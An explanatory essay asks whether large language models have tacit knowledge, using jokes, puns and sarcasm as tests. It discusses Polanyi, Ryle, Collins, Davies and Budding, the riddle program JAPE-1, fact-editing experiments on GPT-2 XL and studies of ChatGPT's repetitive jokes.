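# Do large language models hold tacit knowledge? The evidence from humour and sarcasm

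## Tacit knowledge, and why jokes and sarcasm are used to test for it

Tacit knowledge guides what a person does, although the person has not stated it and perhaps could not. Recognising a friend's walk from across the street is an example. Explicit knowledge consists of words, formulas or rules that someone else could pick up and follow. Philosophers and computer scientists ask whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have tacit knowledge too, and some of the evidence comes from jokes and sarcastic remarks.

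Jokes can test for tacit knowledge because understanding one takes knowledge that is hard to put into words. One example is the riddle "Why couldn't the bicycle stand up by itself? Because it was two-tired." To get it, a hearer must know that a bicycle has two tyres, that it falls over when nobody holds it, that "two-tired" and "too tired" sound alike, and that tired people don't want to stand. Most adults could say all of that if asked. Other things the hearer knows are harder to explain. The hearer accepts the answer even though it isn't a real reason why bicycles fall over. The hearer also knows that this is a joke to groan at, that it suits a young child better than a funeral, and that "because it was weary and had two tyres" would ruin it. Most people asked for the rule behind any of these judgements could offer little beyond another example.

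### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi (1891–1976), a Budapest-born physical chemist who later held a chair in social sciences at Manchester, gave tacit knowledge its name. Smith (2003), in *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, traces the idea to Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi's own example was that people can pick out a face they know among thousands, yet usually cannot say how.

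The remark can be read in more than one way. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical paper on later work in this tradition, asks whether "cannot tell" means that we cannot tell everything at one time or that we can never tell it at all. It also raises the harder problem of how something can be both tacit and knowledge. If we can state exactly what a person knows, it is no longer tacit, but if we insist that nobody can state it, it becomes unclear that the person knows anything.

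In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. No scientist succeeded using written sources alone; those who succeeded had all learned something crucial through personal contact. Some used a short lead at the top of the device only because they had copied a design that had one, and the short lead turned out to matter. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* questions whether this was knowledge at all, since the builders were copying and were not sensitive to the length of the lead. The same doubt applies to any system that produces good jokes after exposure to many good jokes.

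In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. He was attacking what he called the intellectualist legend, the belief that to act intelligently is first to consult a rule silently and then to carry it out. His main argument is a regress. A person can consult a rule well or badly, because they have to choose the one relevant maxim out of thousands and fit it to the situation. If every intelligent act needed an earlier act of intelligent consultation, that consultation would need another before it, and nobody could ever begin. So some intelligent action must go ahead without consulting a rule. One of Ryle's examples is the wit, who makes good jokes and spots bad ones but "cannot tell us or himself any recipes for them".

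Ryle thought intelligence required more than a good performance. A well-regulated clock keeps time and a trained circus seal performs its tricks without a mistake, but we call neither of them intelligent. A skilled person applies standards as well as meeting them, which shows in a readiness to catch slips, repeat successes and learn from other people's examples. A parrot could make a witty remark at the right moment and get no credit for a sense of humour. For Ryle, the difference between the parrot and a humorist lies in what else we can expect each of them to do, which an observer can check, rather than in a secret event that happens only in the humorist.

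Collins went on to sort tacit knowledge by what stands in the way of writing it down. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, distinguished three kinds:

- Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that somebody could describe but has not. People keep secrets, or fail to notice that the other person lacks a piece of the story. Much of what the laser builders picked up from one another was of this kind.
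- Somatic tacit knowledge is what a body can do and its owner cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and a person acquires it by taking part. The rules of a language are the standard example, and so is knowing how to behave in traffic on that same bicycle.

Balancing on a bicycle also shows why Collins treats some kinds of tacit knowledge as more deeply tacit than others. Polanyi worked out that a rider who tips by an angle α must steer into a curve whose radius r is proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed. No human rides by that formula, but a robot with faster reactions might, so Collins concludes that this part of cycling is less tacit than it looked. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, he illustrates collective knowledge with the example of a master baker. Machines can take over much of the baker's work,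 but they can't judge how far a loaf may stray from the ideal and still be acceptable, because that standard belongs to the people who eat the bread. Collins thinks that relational and somatic knowledge could in principle become explicit and that collective knowledge could not, "as far as we can foresee". He also declines to credit machines with any knowledge, because they do not share our social life.

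*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects to the treatment of the robot, and the objection seems right. We can learn something about the task of riding from a formula that lets a robot ride, but the formula changes nothing in a human rider who balances without it. Similarly, if a linguist published a complete theory of puns, a comedian who never read it would know how to pun as tacitly as before. Whether a person or a program has tacit knowledge depends on what guides that person or program, not on what anyone else has written down.

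Jokes probably draw on all three of Collins's kinds, which he says usually occur together. Timing and tone of voice are partly bodily. The sense of what is stale, what is cruel and who may tease whom seems collective. A written joke lacks the teller's voice and pauses, so a text-only test depends heavily on the collective kind, which Collins thinks a machine is least likely to have.

### Jokes, irony and sarcasm

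People have long tried to write down the rules of humour, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2,500 years of theories have produced little consensus. The dominant account is now the incongruity theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor* summarises as the view that we laugh at what violates our mental patterns and expectations. In the 1970s the psychologists Thomas Shultz and Jerry Suls added a second step, resolution, in which the hearer gets pleasure from finding an unexpected way to make sense of the violation. The Stanford entry's example is Mae West's line, "Marriage is a great institution, but I'm not ready for an institution." The second "institution" jars until the hearer sees that it means an asylum. In the bicycle riddle, the question leads the hearer to expect a mechanical answer, "too tired" violates that expectation, and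 the pun on "two-tyred" resolves it.

Incongruity and resolution describe many jokes well, but they are far from precise instructions for making one. The computer scientist Graeme Ritchie tried to turn them into something a program could run. In *Developing the Incongruity-Resolution Theory*, Ritchie (1999) found no precise statement of the theory or of either of its main terms, and at least two versions in circulation. In one version, the opening of the joke has two readings, the audience sees only the obvious one, and the punchline makes them notice the other. In the second, the punchline doesn't follow from the opening until the hearer finds a rule that connects them. Suls's example was O'Riley, on trial for armed robbery, who hears the verdict "not guilty" and asks whether he can keep the money.

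Specialists do not always agree on where the incongruity in a joke is. Ritchie discusses a riddle about a cookie that cried because its mother "had been a wafer so long". Shultz held that hearers first take "wafer" as a biscuit, find that odd, and then hear "away for". Two other researchers reported from an informal study that most people hear "away for" first. Another pair counted three incongruities in the riddle, including that a cookie has a mother. Incongruity is also not enough for humour. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Sophocles' Oedipus, who vows to hunt down a killer without knowing that he is the killer. An audience may enjoy that mismatch without finding it funny.

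In *What's So Funny About That?*, the philosopher Kieran Setiya points out that we can give reasons why a particular joke is funny, and so jokes are not beyond analysis. That is true, and it is compatible with everything above, because explaining why a joke one has heard is funny is different from having a rule that would produce the next one.

A pun is a joke that relies on one word or sound having two meanings, as in "What do you use to flatten a ghost? A spirit level." Irony is saying one thing while meaning something at odds with it, as when someone looks out at a downpour and says, "Lovely day for a picnic." Sarcasm is irony that the speaker uses to mock or criticise and intends the hearer to notice, such as saying "Nice parking" to a driver who has just flattened the hedge.

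Ridicule seems to distinguish sarcasm from irony. *The Differential Role of Ridicule in Sarcasm and Irony* (2009) reports experiments in which one group of undergraduates rated remarks as examples of sarcasm and another rated them as examples of irony. When the experimenters varied how much a remark ridiculed someone, only the sarcasm ratings changed. But the reference entry *Irony* notes that young Americans now tend to say "sarcasm" for both, so a collection of "sarcastic" remarks may well contain plain irony.

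The same entry criticises the textbook definition of irony as saying the opposite of what one means. A parent who looks into a wrecked bedroom and says "I do love a tidy room" is being sarcastic, but does love tidy rooms. Kreuz observes in *What Irony Is Not* that with irony "we know it when we see it" but have trouble explaining it, which could also describe tacit knowledge in general. Theorists still disagree about how a hearer recognises the mockery from the words.

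### Programs with rules and models without them

Researchers have written down rules for one small area of humour, the punning riddle. Binsted and Ritchie's *An implemented model of punning riddles* describes JAPE-1, a 1994 program. It had a dictionary of ordinary words with plain facts about them, a list of words that sound alike or have two senses, a set of templates, and six patterns, called schemata, that fix how the words in a pun must relate to one another. One schema takes a familiar phrase such as "woolly jumper", switches "jumper" to its other sense, a thing that jumps, and looks up something woolly and a word for jumping. A template then turns the result into a riddle: "What do you call a sheep that can leap? A woolly jumper." Finally, the program discards any answer that would be a genuine phrase with its ordinary meaning.

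Fourteen volunteers scored 188 of the program's riddles from 0 ("Not a joke") to 5 ("Really good"). The average was 1.5, and Binsted and Ritchie summed up the output as "jokes, but pathetic ones". They did not test human riddles for comparison, so the score is hard to interpret, and they suspected that riddles of this type are not very funny whoever writes them. Some of the better ones, such as the one that calls a murderer with fibre a cereal killer, already existed as jokes. One weak riddle arose because a volunteer had filed "hanger" under "device". JAPE-1 generated a riddle about what kind of device has wings, with the answer "An aeroplane hanger", which scored 0.5. All the program's knowledge of puns was explicit, so a person with a dictionary could follow the same steps by hand.

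Developers train a language model instead of writing such steps for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages. In pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and it learns to predict text. Each time it errs, an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its processing units. In post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples, reward outputs that people prefer and penalise those they dislike. The result is a very large set of numbers, none of which is a rule about puns in the sense in which JAPE-1's schemata are rules.

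Researchers differ on what this implies for humour. Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025), in *Who's Laughing Now?*, a survey of the field, see a built-in conflict between training, which pushes a model towards likely text, and jokes, which have to break an expectation. The conflict may be smaller than it sounds, since a punchline is the likely continuation after the first line of a riddle. The psychologist Malte Elson (2025), in *Do ChatGPT and Co. understand humor?*, writes that the models apply no theory of humour and instead reconstruct regularities from what people have written. He adds that people, too, learn what is funny from patterns without necessarily understanding why.

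The absence of explicit rules is a reason to ask whether a model has tacit knowledge, but it doesn't show that the model has any. A collection of old jokes contains no rules either, and it has no tacit knowledge.

### Three questions

Humour and sarcasm are convenient tests of tacit knowledge because they have no explicit rules, but people can still judge whether a riddle works or a reply has missed the point.

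**Does the model act correctly on new cases?** Acting can mean telling a joke, picking out the funny sentence, guessing which of two captions an audience will prefer, or answering a sarcastic message as its sender meant it. Elson treats recognising, understanding and producing humour as separate abilities, so success at one does not establish the others. The cases need to be new because a model may only be repeating jokes it has seen. For *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) asked ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times, and the bicycle pun turned up in two wordings, among other jokes that anyone can find online. A model that tells that pun is like Ryle's parrot until it does something comparable with unfamiliar material. Better tests use jokes written after the model's training ended, or old jokes with a small change that ruins the punchline.

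A model's ability to explain a joke is some evidence of understanding but much weaker evidence of tacit knowledge. Loakman and colleagues quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton as saying of a model that "if it can say why a joke's funny, it really does understand". They argue in support that a program may label a sentence as a joke through a statistical fluke, but will hardly ever produce a coherent explanation that way. The usual sign of tacit knowledge, however, is that someone does a thing well and cannot say how, like Ryle's wit or anyone who recognises a face. An explanation is explicit by definition, and the training text probably includes plenty of explanations of old jokes and of incongruity theory. Ryle remarked that a soldier does not become a shrewd general by endorsing the principles of Clausewitz, and a model might likewise recite a theory of puns without being able to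 make one.

A good explanation alone neither proves tacit knowledge nor rules it out. Ryle observed that after Aristotle wrote down his rules of reasoning, people, including Aristotle, went on reasoning without referring to them. A model could explain a joke in terms it took from a textbook while something quite different guided its choice of punchline. Failing to explain a joke does not prove tacit knowledge either, since a parrot cannot explain what it says.

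For the philosopher Martin Davies, a central condition of tacit knowledge is that responses belonging to one pattern have a common cause inside the system. Suppose that two models both handle the puns about the bicycle, the woolly jumper and the cereal killer. One uses a single component for all three, which registers a sound with two meanings. The other has a separate stored response for each joke. Nobody could tell the models apart by their answers to those jokes, but an unfamiliar pun might separate them, and so might an intervention. Disabling the shared component should make the first model fail on all three puns at once, whereas deleting one stored response from the second should make it fail on only that joke.

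## The philosophical arguments over whether a language model can have tacit knowledge

Martin Davies set out his condition of a common cause in a 1990 paper on neural networks, which include language models. He concluded that networks of that kind could not meet all his conditions for tacit knowledge. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can meet them and that some probably do. Harry Collins, who thinks the deepest tacit knowledge belongs to communities, remains doubtful. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, base this doubt on how scientists learn from one another. The two sides are partly answering different questions, since Budding asks how a model stores what it has learned, while Collins and Thorne ask what it had the chance to learn.

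### Between obeying a rule and having it written down

Davies placed tacit knowledge between two other ways of having a rule. In the weaker way, a system merely conforms, meaning that its behaviour matches the rule, whatever produces that behaviour. In the stronger way, the system stores the rule as a statement that it looks up and applies, as the riddle program JAPE-1 did with its schemata. A system with tacit knowledge of a rule has no such statement, but something inside it carries out the operation that the rule describes.

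Budding uses a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs to show why conforming to a rule is not enough for tacit knowledge of it. The network's answers fit the rule that pointed ears mean a cat and floppy ears a dog, and they may fit equally well the rule that slit pupils mean a cat and round pupils a dog. Testing the network on a picture of a floppy-eared dog with slit pupils would show which rule predicts its answers better, but either rule would still only describe the answers, without identifying what inside the network produces them.

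The philosopher W. V. Quine made a similar point in 1970 against the linguist Noam Chomsky, who had proposed that speakers have tacit knowledge of grammatical rules they cannot state. Many different sets of rules fit the sentences people utter, and Quine asked how we can tell which set guides a speaker who has stated none of them. In humour, likewise, Ritchie's two versions of incongruity and resolution might both fit the same person's laughter at the same jokes, and the person could not say which, if either, explains the laughter.

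Davies's account offers a way to answer Quine, which is to look at causes. Two sets of rules that predict the same behaviour can still differ over which responses share machinery, and somebody who interferes with the machinery can find out. Davies set three conditions for crediting a network with tacit knowledge of a rule:

- **Meaningful inputs and outputs.** What goes in and what comes out must stand for something, so that an observer can say which cases belong to one pattern.
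- **A common cause for each pattern.** One internal mechanism must produce all the responses that belong together.
- **A shared input property.** The inputs that belong together must have some feature in common that sets the mechanism off. Davies called this syntactic structure, but he meant a physical feature of the input and not its grammar.

Language models take in and produce words, so there is little argument that they meet the condition about meaning. The dispute is over common causes and what triggers them.

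A researcher who takes a network apart may be able to write down the rule it uses. Budding distinguishes between rules that an observer could recover with enough work and structures that nobody could describe even in principle, and accepts that a recoverable rule is in one sense explicit. But if whether knowledge is tacit depends on what guides the system, a researcher's description of how a network makes puns would leave the network's own knowledge as tacit as before.

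### Two networks that know where the Eiffel Tower is

Budding illustrates the conditions with a small imaginary network that correctly completes sentences such as "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" with either "Paris" or "Berlin". An engineer could build it with one internal process for each landmark, so that the same process handles every sentence about the Eiffel Tower. Its answers would then have common causes that match the facts. The engineer could also store each sentence with its own answer, so that two sentences about the Eiffel Tower share no internal process. This network would answer the stored sentences just as well, but it would have memorised them, and Davies would not credit it with tacit knowledge of where the tower is.

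If an experimenter alters the Eiffel Tower process in the network with common causes so that it yields "Berlin", the endings of all the sentences about the tower change, while the sentences about the Brandenburg Gate do not. In the memorising network, the same alteration changes only one sentence.

A contrast between one shared mechanism and separate stored jokes is too simple for puns, because a model could fall between the two. Take four riddles. A baker gives his wife a bunch of flours on Valentine's Day, and he grows his roses in a flour bed. A rabbit keeps its fur neat with a hare brush, and after a bath it uses a hare dryer. Imagine three models that can tell all four:

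- The memorising model has stored each riddle whole.
- The word-pair model has one mechanism linking "flour" with "flower" and another linking "hare" with "hair", and uses them whenever those words come up.
- The punning model has the same links and also a general mechanism. Given any two words that sound alike, it finds a familiar phrase containing one of them and supplies a situation that calls for the other.

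Damaging the memorising model's stored text of the flour-bed riddle would not affect its response to the bunch-of-flours riddle. Cutting the word-pair model's link between "flour" and "flower" would disrupt its responses to both baker riddles but not to the two rabbit riddles. Damaging the punning model's general mechanism would disrupt its responses to all four riddles and to puns it had never met, although it could still report that "hare" and "hair" sound alike.

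By Davies's standard, the word-pair model has tacit knowledge of two facts about English sounds, and only the punning model has tacit knowledge of how to make a pun. A common cause is always the cause of some particular pattern, so the question "does the model have tacit knowledge of humour?" is too coarse to answer. Behaviour is also a weak guide. English has a limited stock of sound-alikes, and people have probably punned in print on most of the common ones, so a word-pair model with a long enough list could look much like a punning model. A newly coined word that sounds like an old one would make a better test.

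### Why Davies said no, and Budding's reply

Davies thought networks would fail on the input side. The networks he had in mind represent "coffee" with a pattern of activity spread over many units rather than a single fixed symbol. The pattern depends on the surrounding words, so it differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky had named this the dimension shift. If no single pattern appears in every input about coffee, a common cause has nothing constant to respond to. Different sentences about coffee may then take different routes through the network, and the condition of a common cause fails as well.

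Budding replies that Davies's condition is too strict. Language models begin by turning each word into an embedding, a long list of numbers that works like a position in space, and words with similar meanings end up near one another. Budding argues that nearby patterns can play the role for which Davies required identical ones, because the network can process them in similar ways.

The reply is plausible, but it leaves open how near is near enough and whether neighbours share a mechanism. Budding grants that it is hard to confirm that the routes are identical, and relies on experiments that alter models for indirect support.

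Budding may have conceded more than necessary on one point. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model's arithmetic, in which each word starts as its embedding plus a list of numbers marking its position in the sentence. The embedding of "coffee" is the same in both phrases, and context changes the pattern only in later layers. So inputs that share a word do share a feature at the outset, much as Davies required. Budding's looser condition is still necessary for inputs that mean the same thing in different words.

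Budding's argument is harder to apply to puns than to the Eiffel Tower because it groups inputs by meaning. A pun on "flour" and "flower" works because the words' meanings are far apart, and the baker riddles and the rabbit riddles have no subject in common. The riddles share a relation between sound and meaning, so a common cause for punning would have to be triggered by a shared feature other than meaning, such as similarity of sound or the form of a riddle. A model trained on text never hears the words, so it would have to learn that they sound alike from rhymes, misspellings and people's remarks about pronunciation. This is possible, but similarity of meaning does not account for it.

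Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, takes the same dimension shift as evidence that neural networks resemble people who have tacit knowledge. He starts from Polanyi's view that we attend from many small clues to the whole they make up, and lose the whole when we turn back to inspect the clues. Lowney's example is a portrait of the anti-lynching campaigner Ida B. Wells made of many smaller photographs, which no longer looks like a portrait when a viewer studies the photographs one by one. In a neural network, too, many inputs that mean little separately combine into a meaningful output, and the concepts we use for the output do not quite fit the processing that produces it. Jokes seem to fit this account well, since a listener who goes through a punchline word by word to see how it works usually stops laughing.

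Davies and Lowney draw opposite conclusions from the same fact because they mean different things by tacit knowledge. Davies is looking for a mechanism that functions like a rule, and shifting patterns make such a mechanism harder to find. For Polanyi and Lowney, it is typical of tacit knowledge that no rule captures the process. Lowney's version gives a weaker test, because almost any network with several layers of processing has the structure he describes, including one that tells bad jokes and perhaps one that has memorised its answers. That structure may explain why a model's skill would be hard to put into words, if the model has the skill, but it can't show that the model has it.

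### What editing a fact shows

Budding's main evidence is Meng and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 1.5 billion weights. They wanted to know where such a model stores a fact like the location of the Space Needle, and whether they could change the stored fact.

They found the place with a method they call causal tracing. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded all its internal activity as it predicted "Seattle". Then they ran the prompt again with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", which usually made the model get the answer wrong. They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring one piece of internal activity to its original value, to see which pieces brought "Seattle" back. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring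 the activity at a single point, layer 15 at the last word of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The middle-layer feed-forward modules, which process each word's pattern separately, mattered most there.

Meng and colleagues then treated one of these modules as a memory that returns a stored value when it receives a key. The key, k\*, is the pattern for the subject's name, and the value, v\*, is an output that leads the model to predict the new answer. If W is the module's table of weights, the module currently returns Wk\*, and the experimenters wanted a new table Ŵ for which Ŵk\* = v\*, with as little disturbance as possible to everything else. The solution is

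Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

where Λ is proportional to the gap between the desired output and the current one, v\* − Wk\*, and C summarises the keys the module normally receives, which they estimated from Wikipedia text. They call the method ROME, for rank-one model editing. In a test on 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the desired answer 99.8 per cent of the time, compared with 22.2 per cent before editing.

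Budding gives more weight to the effects on other sentences. When Meng and colleagues changed one statement at a time, the new answer usually carried over to paraphrases, while answers about unrelated subjects mostly stayed the same. Budding also describes an edit that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, after which the model wrote of passing the Brandenburg Gate on the walk there. This is roughly what we would expect if the module works as a common cause, but not if the network had memorised separate sentences.

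Budding calls the evidence preliminary, noting that some edits failed to carry over and others may have disturbed unrelated answers. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the work and found that edits elsewhere in the network succeeded about as well as edits at the place causal tracing picked out. A fact may therefore be spread over several layers, and changing an answer by editing one place does not prove that the model stores the fact there.

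A later study, *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), raises a more serious problem. It tested nine recent editing methods on two newer models. In one example, the researchers edited a model to change the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model then completed both "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". When the researchers inserted the negated statement instead, the models still tended to answer "English" to both versions. All nine methods failed on negated questions in all four datasets. The edited models were also much worse at judging whether the new fact was true than at producing the new word.

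Liu and colleagues conclude that an edit probably creates a direct link between a name and a word, much as an attacker can trick an image classifier with a few meaningless changes to a picture. If so, the edit's carry-over to paraphrases is weaker evidence than Budding took it to be, since every paraphrase contains the name. The result does not show that the model's original knowledge was equally shallow, because the edit may have overridden something richer. But it does make editing an unreliable way to find common causes, and Budding's positive case relies heavily on editing.

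Even if editing worked perfectly, its bearing on jokes would be limited. An experimenter could try to edit a model so that it treated "flour" as sounding like "floor" instead of "flower", then check whether it began to joke about bakers who sweep the flour and stopped joking about bunches of flours. Success would show that the model's baker puns share a cause. But JAPE-1 also had a list of words that sound alike, and its riddles were still weak. Knowing which words sound alike is only part of punning, and a person can state that part. It is harder to choose a pair that suits the occasion and order the words so that the surprise comes last.

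ROME also needs one right answer to insert. The experimenters look for a value that makes "Paris" more likely, and there is no corresponding word for "funnier". Meng and colleagues note that their method deals only with factual associations. They also note that the model stores the two directions of a fact separately, so an edit to the Space Needle's location does not change what the model gives as Seattle's famous landmark. A punster, by contrast, has to go from "flour" to "flower" and back at will. Studies that train probes to find sarcastic intent in a model's activity come closer to what a joke requires. The editing work does support the more general point that a system trained only to predict text need not store its answers as a list of separate sentences.

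### Knowledge that people pick up by talking

Collins and Thorne ask where experts get their judgement, and do not discuss common causes. Their main case is from physics. Collins had sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper in which a university physics professor argued that the standard detectors could not work as claimed. One called it professionally done, but they all recognised it as fringe science and chose not to study it further, and Collins asked them why.

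Collins compiled eight reasons from the physicists' answers and his own knowledge of the field. The physicists had never heard of the author or the journal. The journal's authors mostly cited one another. The style seemed off, and the paper resembled a type of attack on relativity that the field had stopped taking seriously. Collins added that the physicists' training had already directed their attention elsewhere. He and Thorne regard nearly all of these criteria as tacit, and think physicists acquire them mainly through talk in small groups of people who trust one another. A language model is trained on the journals and some informal writing, but it has not taken part in those conversations.

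Counting words would be a poor substitute for expert judgement. New ideas are rare in print when they first appear, so judging ideas by how often physicists mention them would mean dismissing every innovation along with every crank theory. Experts make some allowance for exceptions. One of Collins's respondents mentioned the risk of missing an unknown Einstein, and physicists once gave serious attention to an implausible claim by Joseph Weber, a pioneer of gravitational-wave physics, because he had earned their respect.

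Collins and Thorne add that their argument applies to every kind of knowledge, so it ought to apply to comedy. Comedians presumably learn in dressing rooms which premises are overused and who has been stealing material, and office workers know which jokes about the boss are safe this week. Little of this is published while it is still current.

The argument is weakest where it moves from "people learn this by talking" to "a model cannot learn it from text". Collins and Thorne themselves count emails and text messages as a continuation of conversation once the people have met face to face, so conversation does not always require sound. Much talk now exists as text in forum threads, comment sections, subtitles and transcripts, and much of it consists of people teasing one another and explaining why a remark was unacceptable. Collections of votes on jokes also record preferences that the voters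 never put into words. Together, these sources provide a richer record of humour than the gravitational-wave physicists have left of their private opinions.

The written record still leaves out closed groups, but every person is an outsider to nearly all of them. A woman from Leeds who misses the jokes on a submarine may still have a sense of humour. The omission is a strong argument that models lack tacit knowledge of insider jokes and very new ones, but a much weaker argument for the riddles, captions and sarcastic remarks that most adults in a culture can follow.

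Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) mention in *Large language models eroding science understanding* that Collins is not a physicist, but that after 45 years among gravitational-wave researchers he has twice passed as one in tests where judges compared written answers. He learned by immersion in the community's talk, without a physicist's training. Collins and Thorne accept that a model placed in such a group might pick up understanding in the same way. They think it would still lack something, as they say Collins does, because it would not have served a general apprenticeship in physics first. People learn their community's talk in a certain order and under supervision, while developers train a model on whatever they have collected. This difference lies in how the model is trained, so a developer could change it.

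Collins and Thorne tested their view with a variation on the Monty Hall problem, in which a game show hides a car behind one of three doors and goats behind the other two. A contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers a switch. The contestant should accept, because the first pick is wrong two times out of three. In the new version, the players are the few survivors of an apocalypse. In April 2025 Collins and Thorne put it to 20 language models, all of which advised switching to win the car, without taking into account that a survivor might prefer the goat.

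They also explained the original puzzle to people, asked them the question, and kept ten answers. All ten raised the possibility that the goat was now the better prize, in which case the contestant should usually stay put. One person ended with "It's about context, innit?", and another proposed switching to the open door, where the goat was already visible.

The puzzle is built much like a joke, since it leads the hearer towards a familiar answer that one unstated fact overturns. That makes the result striking, but the comparison between people and models was not quite even. Collins and Thorne discarded four of the 14 human replies, two because they gave no explanation and two because the writers had started disputing the original puzzle. The people also knew that a researcher had sent them an odd question and wanted their reasons. The models date from the spring of 2025, and newer ones have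 replaced them.

A larger problem is that it is unclear what would count against the theory. Collins and Thorne predict that models will soon solve the apocalypse version, because people will have written about it or developers will have patched it. They explain an earlier success in the same way. In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser found that ChatGPT still advised switching when the doors were made of glass. Later versions got this right, presumably after people had discussed it online. On this reading, failures count as evidence that a model lacks understanding, but later successes don't count as evidence that it has any.

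One result in Collins and Thorne's own paper does not fit their argument. Collins tried another version in which the doors were solid but the goats had fouled the floor on their way in. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, which Collins and Thorne call a puzzle. As far as anyone knows, nobody had published a discussion of that version. Perhaps the model had learned something general about visible clues from discussions of glass doors, as a person might. A fair test would use many new, unpublished variations and count successes as well as failures.

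### Whether it is knowledge, and whether "tacit" adds anything

Some philosophers would reject Budding's conclusion even if the experiments had gone perfectly, because they think a hidden mechanism is not enough for knowledge. Knowledge normally involves belief, and belief involves concepts. A person who knows that Paris is the capital of France has some idea of what France and a capital are. The states that Davies describes don't require such concepts, since a speaker can follow a grammatical rule without having the concepts to state it or being aware of following it. Gareth Evans, whose work Davies's account builds on, added that such a state serves one narrow purpose, such as forming sentences, whereas a belief can serve many. Budding acknowledges the objection but sets it aside, keeping the word "knowledge" mainly because Davies and the technical literature use it.

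The demand for concepts seems too strict for humour. A six-year-old who laughs at the flour bed and then makes up a hare joke has no concept of a homophone, but it would be odd to deny that the child knows something about puns. Evans's point about narrow use is more helpful because an experimenter can test it. Somebody who believed that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English would say so, would mark the statement true, and would not complete the negated sentence with "English". The edited models that Liu and colleagues tested could produce the edited answer but were poor at the other two tasks, so the edit did not give them anything much like a belief. Similarly, if whatever lets a model produce a pun also helps it detect one in a stranger's sentence, reject a spoiled version and avoid an accidental pun in a letter of condolence, the case for calling it knowledge is much stronger than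 if it only helps the model complete riddles.

The other objection is that the word "tacit" may add nothing to a description of what a model knows. In "Polanyi's Revenge", a 2021 essay for Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati accepts that learning from examples succeeded at recognising faces and voices, where people have no theory to give a machine. But he complains that engineers had begun to use it for everything, including tasks with rules that anyone could write down. Researchers trained a network on billions of examples to solve Rubik's Cube, whose rules are simple. He had heard that companies were turning their written procedures into data so that a system could learn them from the data. In his terms, the systems were relearning explicit knowledge as tacit knowledge.

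If "tacit" means only "learned from examples and not stored as a rule", then every trained network has tacit knowledge of whatever it can do, and finding some in a language model is no discovery. Davies's account avoids this problem, because a network that memorised each case would fail its condition of a common cause. But the account can also apply to knowledge that can be put into words, whereas Polanyi's remark was about knowing more than we can tell. Budding's central example is the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, which both people and the model can state. "Tacit" in Budding's sense describes how a network holds a piece of knowledge, so it might apply to the multiplication table as easily as to a sense of timing.

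In Kambhampati's division, humour belongs with faces and voices as something people recognise without a working theory, so it suits the question better than capital cities do. Unlike the systems he had in mind, however, a language model learns from text, which includes joke manuals, reviews and theories of humour as well as jokes. Some of what it has absorbed about comedy therefore began as explicit advice, and finding a common cause for its puns would not be enough to show that its knowledge goes beyond what people have written down. The model would also have to do better than it could by following the written advice, for instance by choosing the caption an audience prefers when the manuals give no reason to choose it.

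## What models produce when asked for a joke, and why they repeat themselves

The most direct way to test a model's humour is to ask it for a joke. Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT for one a thousand times in January 2023, about two months after its release, and mostly got the same few puns. Newer models repeat themselves too. Whether this is evidence against tacit knowledge of humour depends on why the models repeat themselves.

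### A thousand requests to ChatGPT

Jentzsch and Kersting used ten wordings, such as "I would love to hear a joke", and opened a new conversation for each request so that one joke could not influence the next. One wording drew several jokes at a time, which brought the total to 1,008. Many of these differed only in an opening phrase or told the same pun in slightly different words. After the researchers merged them, 25 jokes made up more than 90 per cent of the total. Four jokes came up 502 times between them:

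- The scarecrow won an award because he was outstanding in his field (140 times).
- The tomato turned red because it saw the salad dressing (122).
- The maths book was sad because it had too many problems (121).
- Scientists don't trust atoms because they make up everything (119).

The least frequent joke on the list, about an alligator in a vest who is an investigator, came up five times. All 25 jokes on the list were already online in the same wording. All but one of the 1,008 jokes were a question followed by an answer.

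The published counts allow a simple measure of the repetition. The chance that two separate requests both return the scarecrow joke is (140/1,008)², or about 0.019. Adding up the same square for each of the 25 jokes gives the chance that two requests return the same joke, whichever it is:

Σ (nᵢ/1,008)² ≈ 0.077

Here nᵢ is the number of times joke i appeared. If a program picked evenly from a list of N jokes, any two of its picks would match with probability 1/N, so ChatGPT repeated itself about as often as a program with 13 jokes.

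Two findings count against Jentzsch and Kersting's suspicion that OpenAI had given ChatGPT a fixed list of jokes. If it had picked from 25 jokes at random, each would have come up about 40 times, but the counts ran from 5 to 140. ChatGPT also altered jokes, which a fixed list would not explain. About half of the 99 responses that did not match the top 25 were variations on those jokes. In one, a man put his watch in the blender because he wanted to make time fly. In another, he put his money in the blender, again to make time fly. The second version doesn't work, and it seems to mix the watch joke with one of the top 25, in which a man blends his money to make liquid assets.

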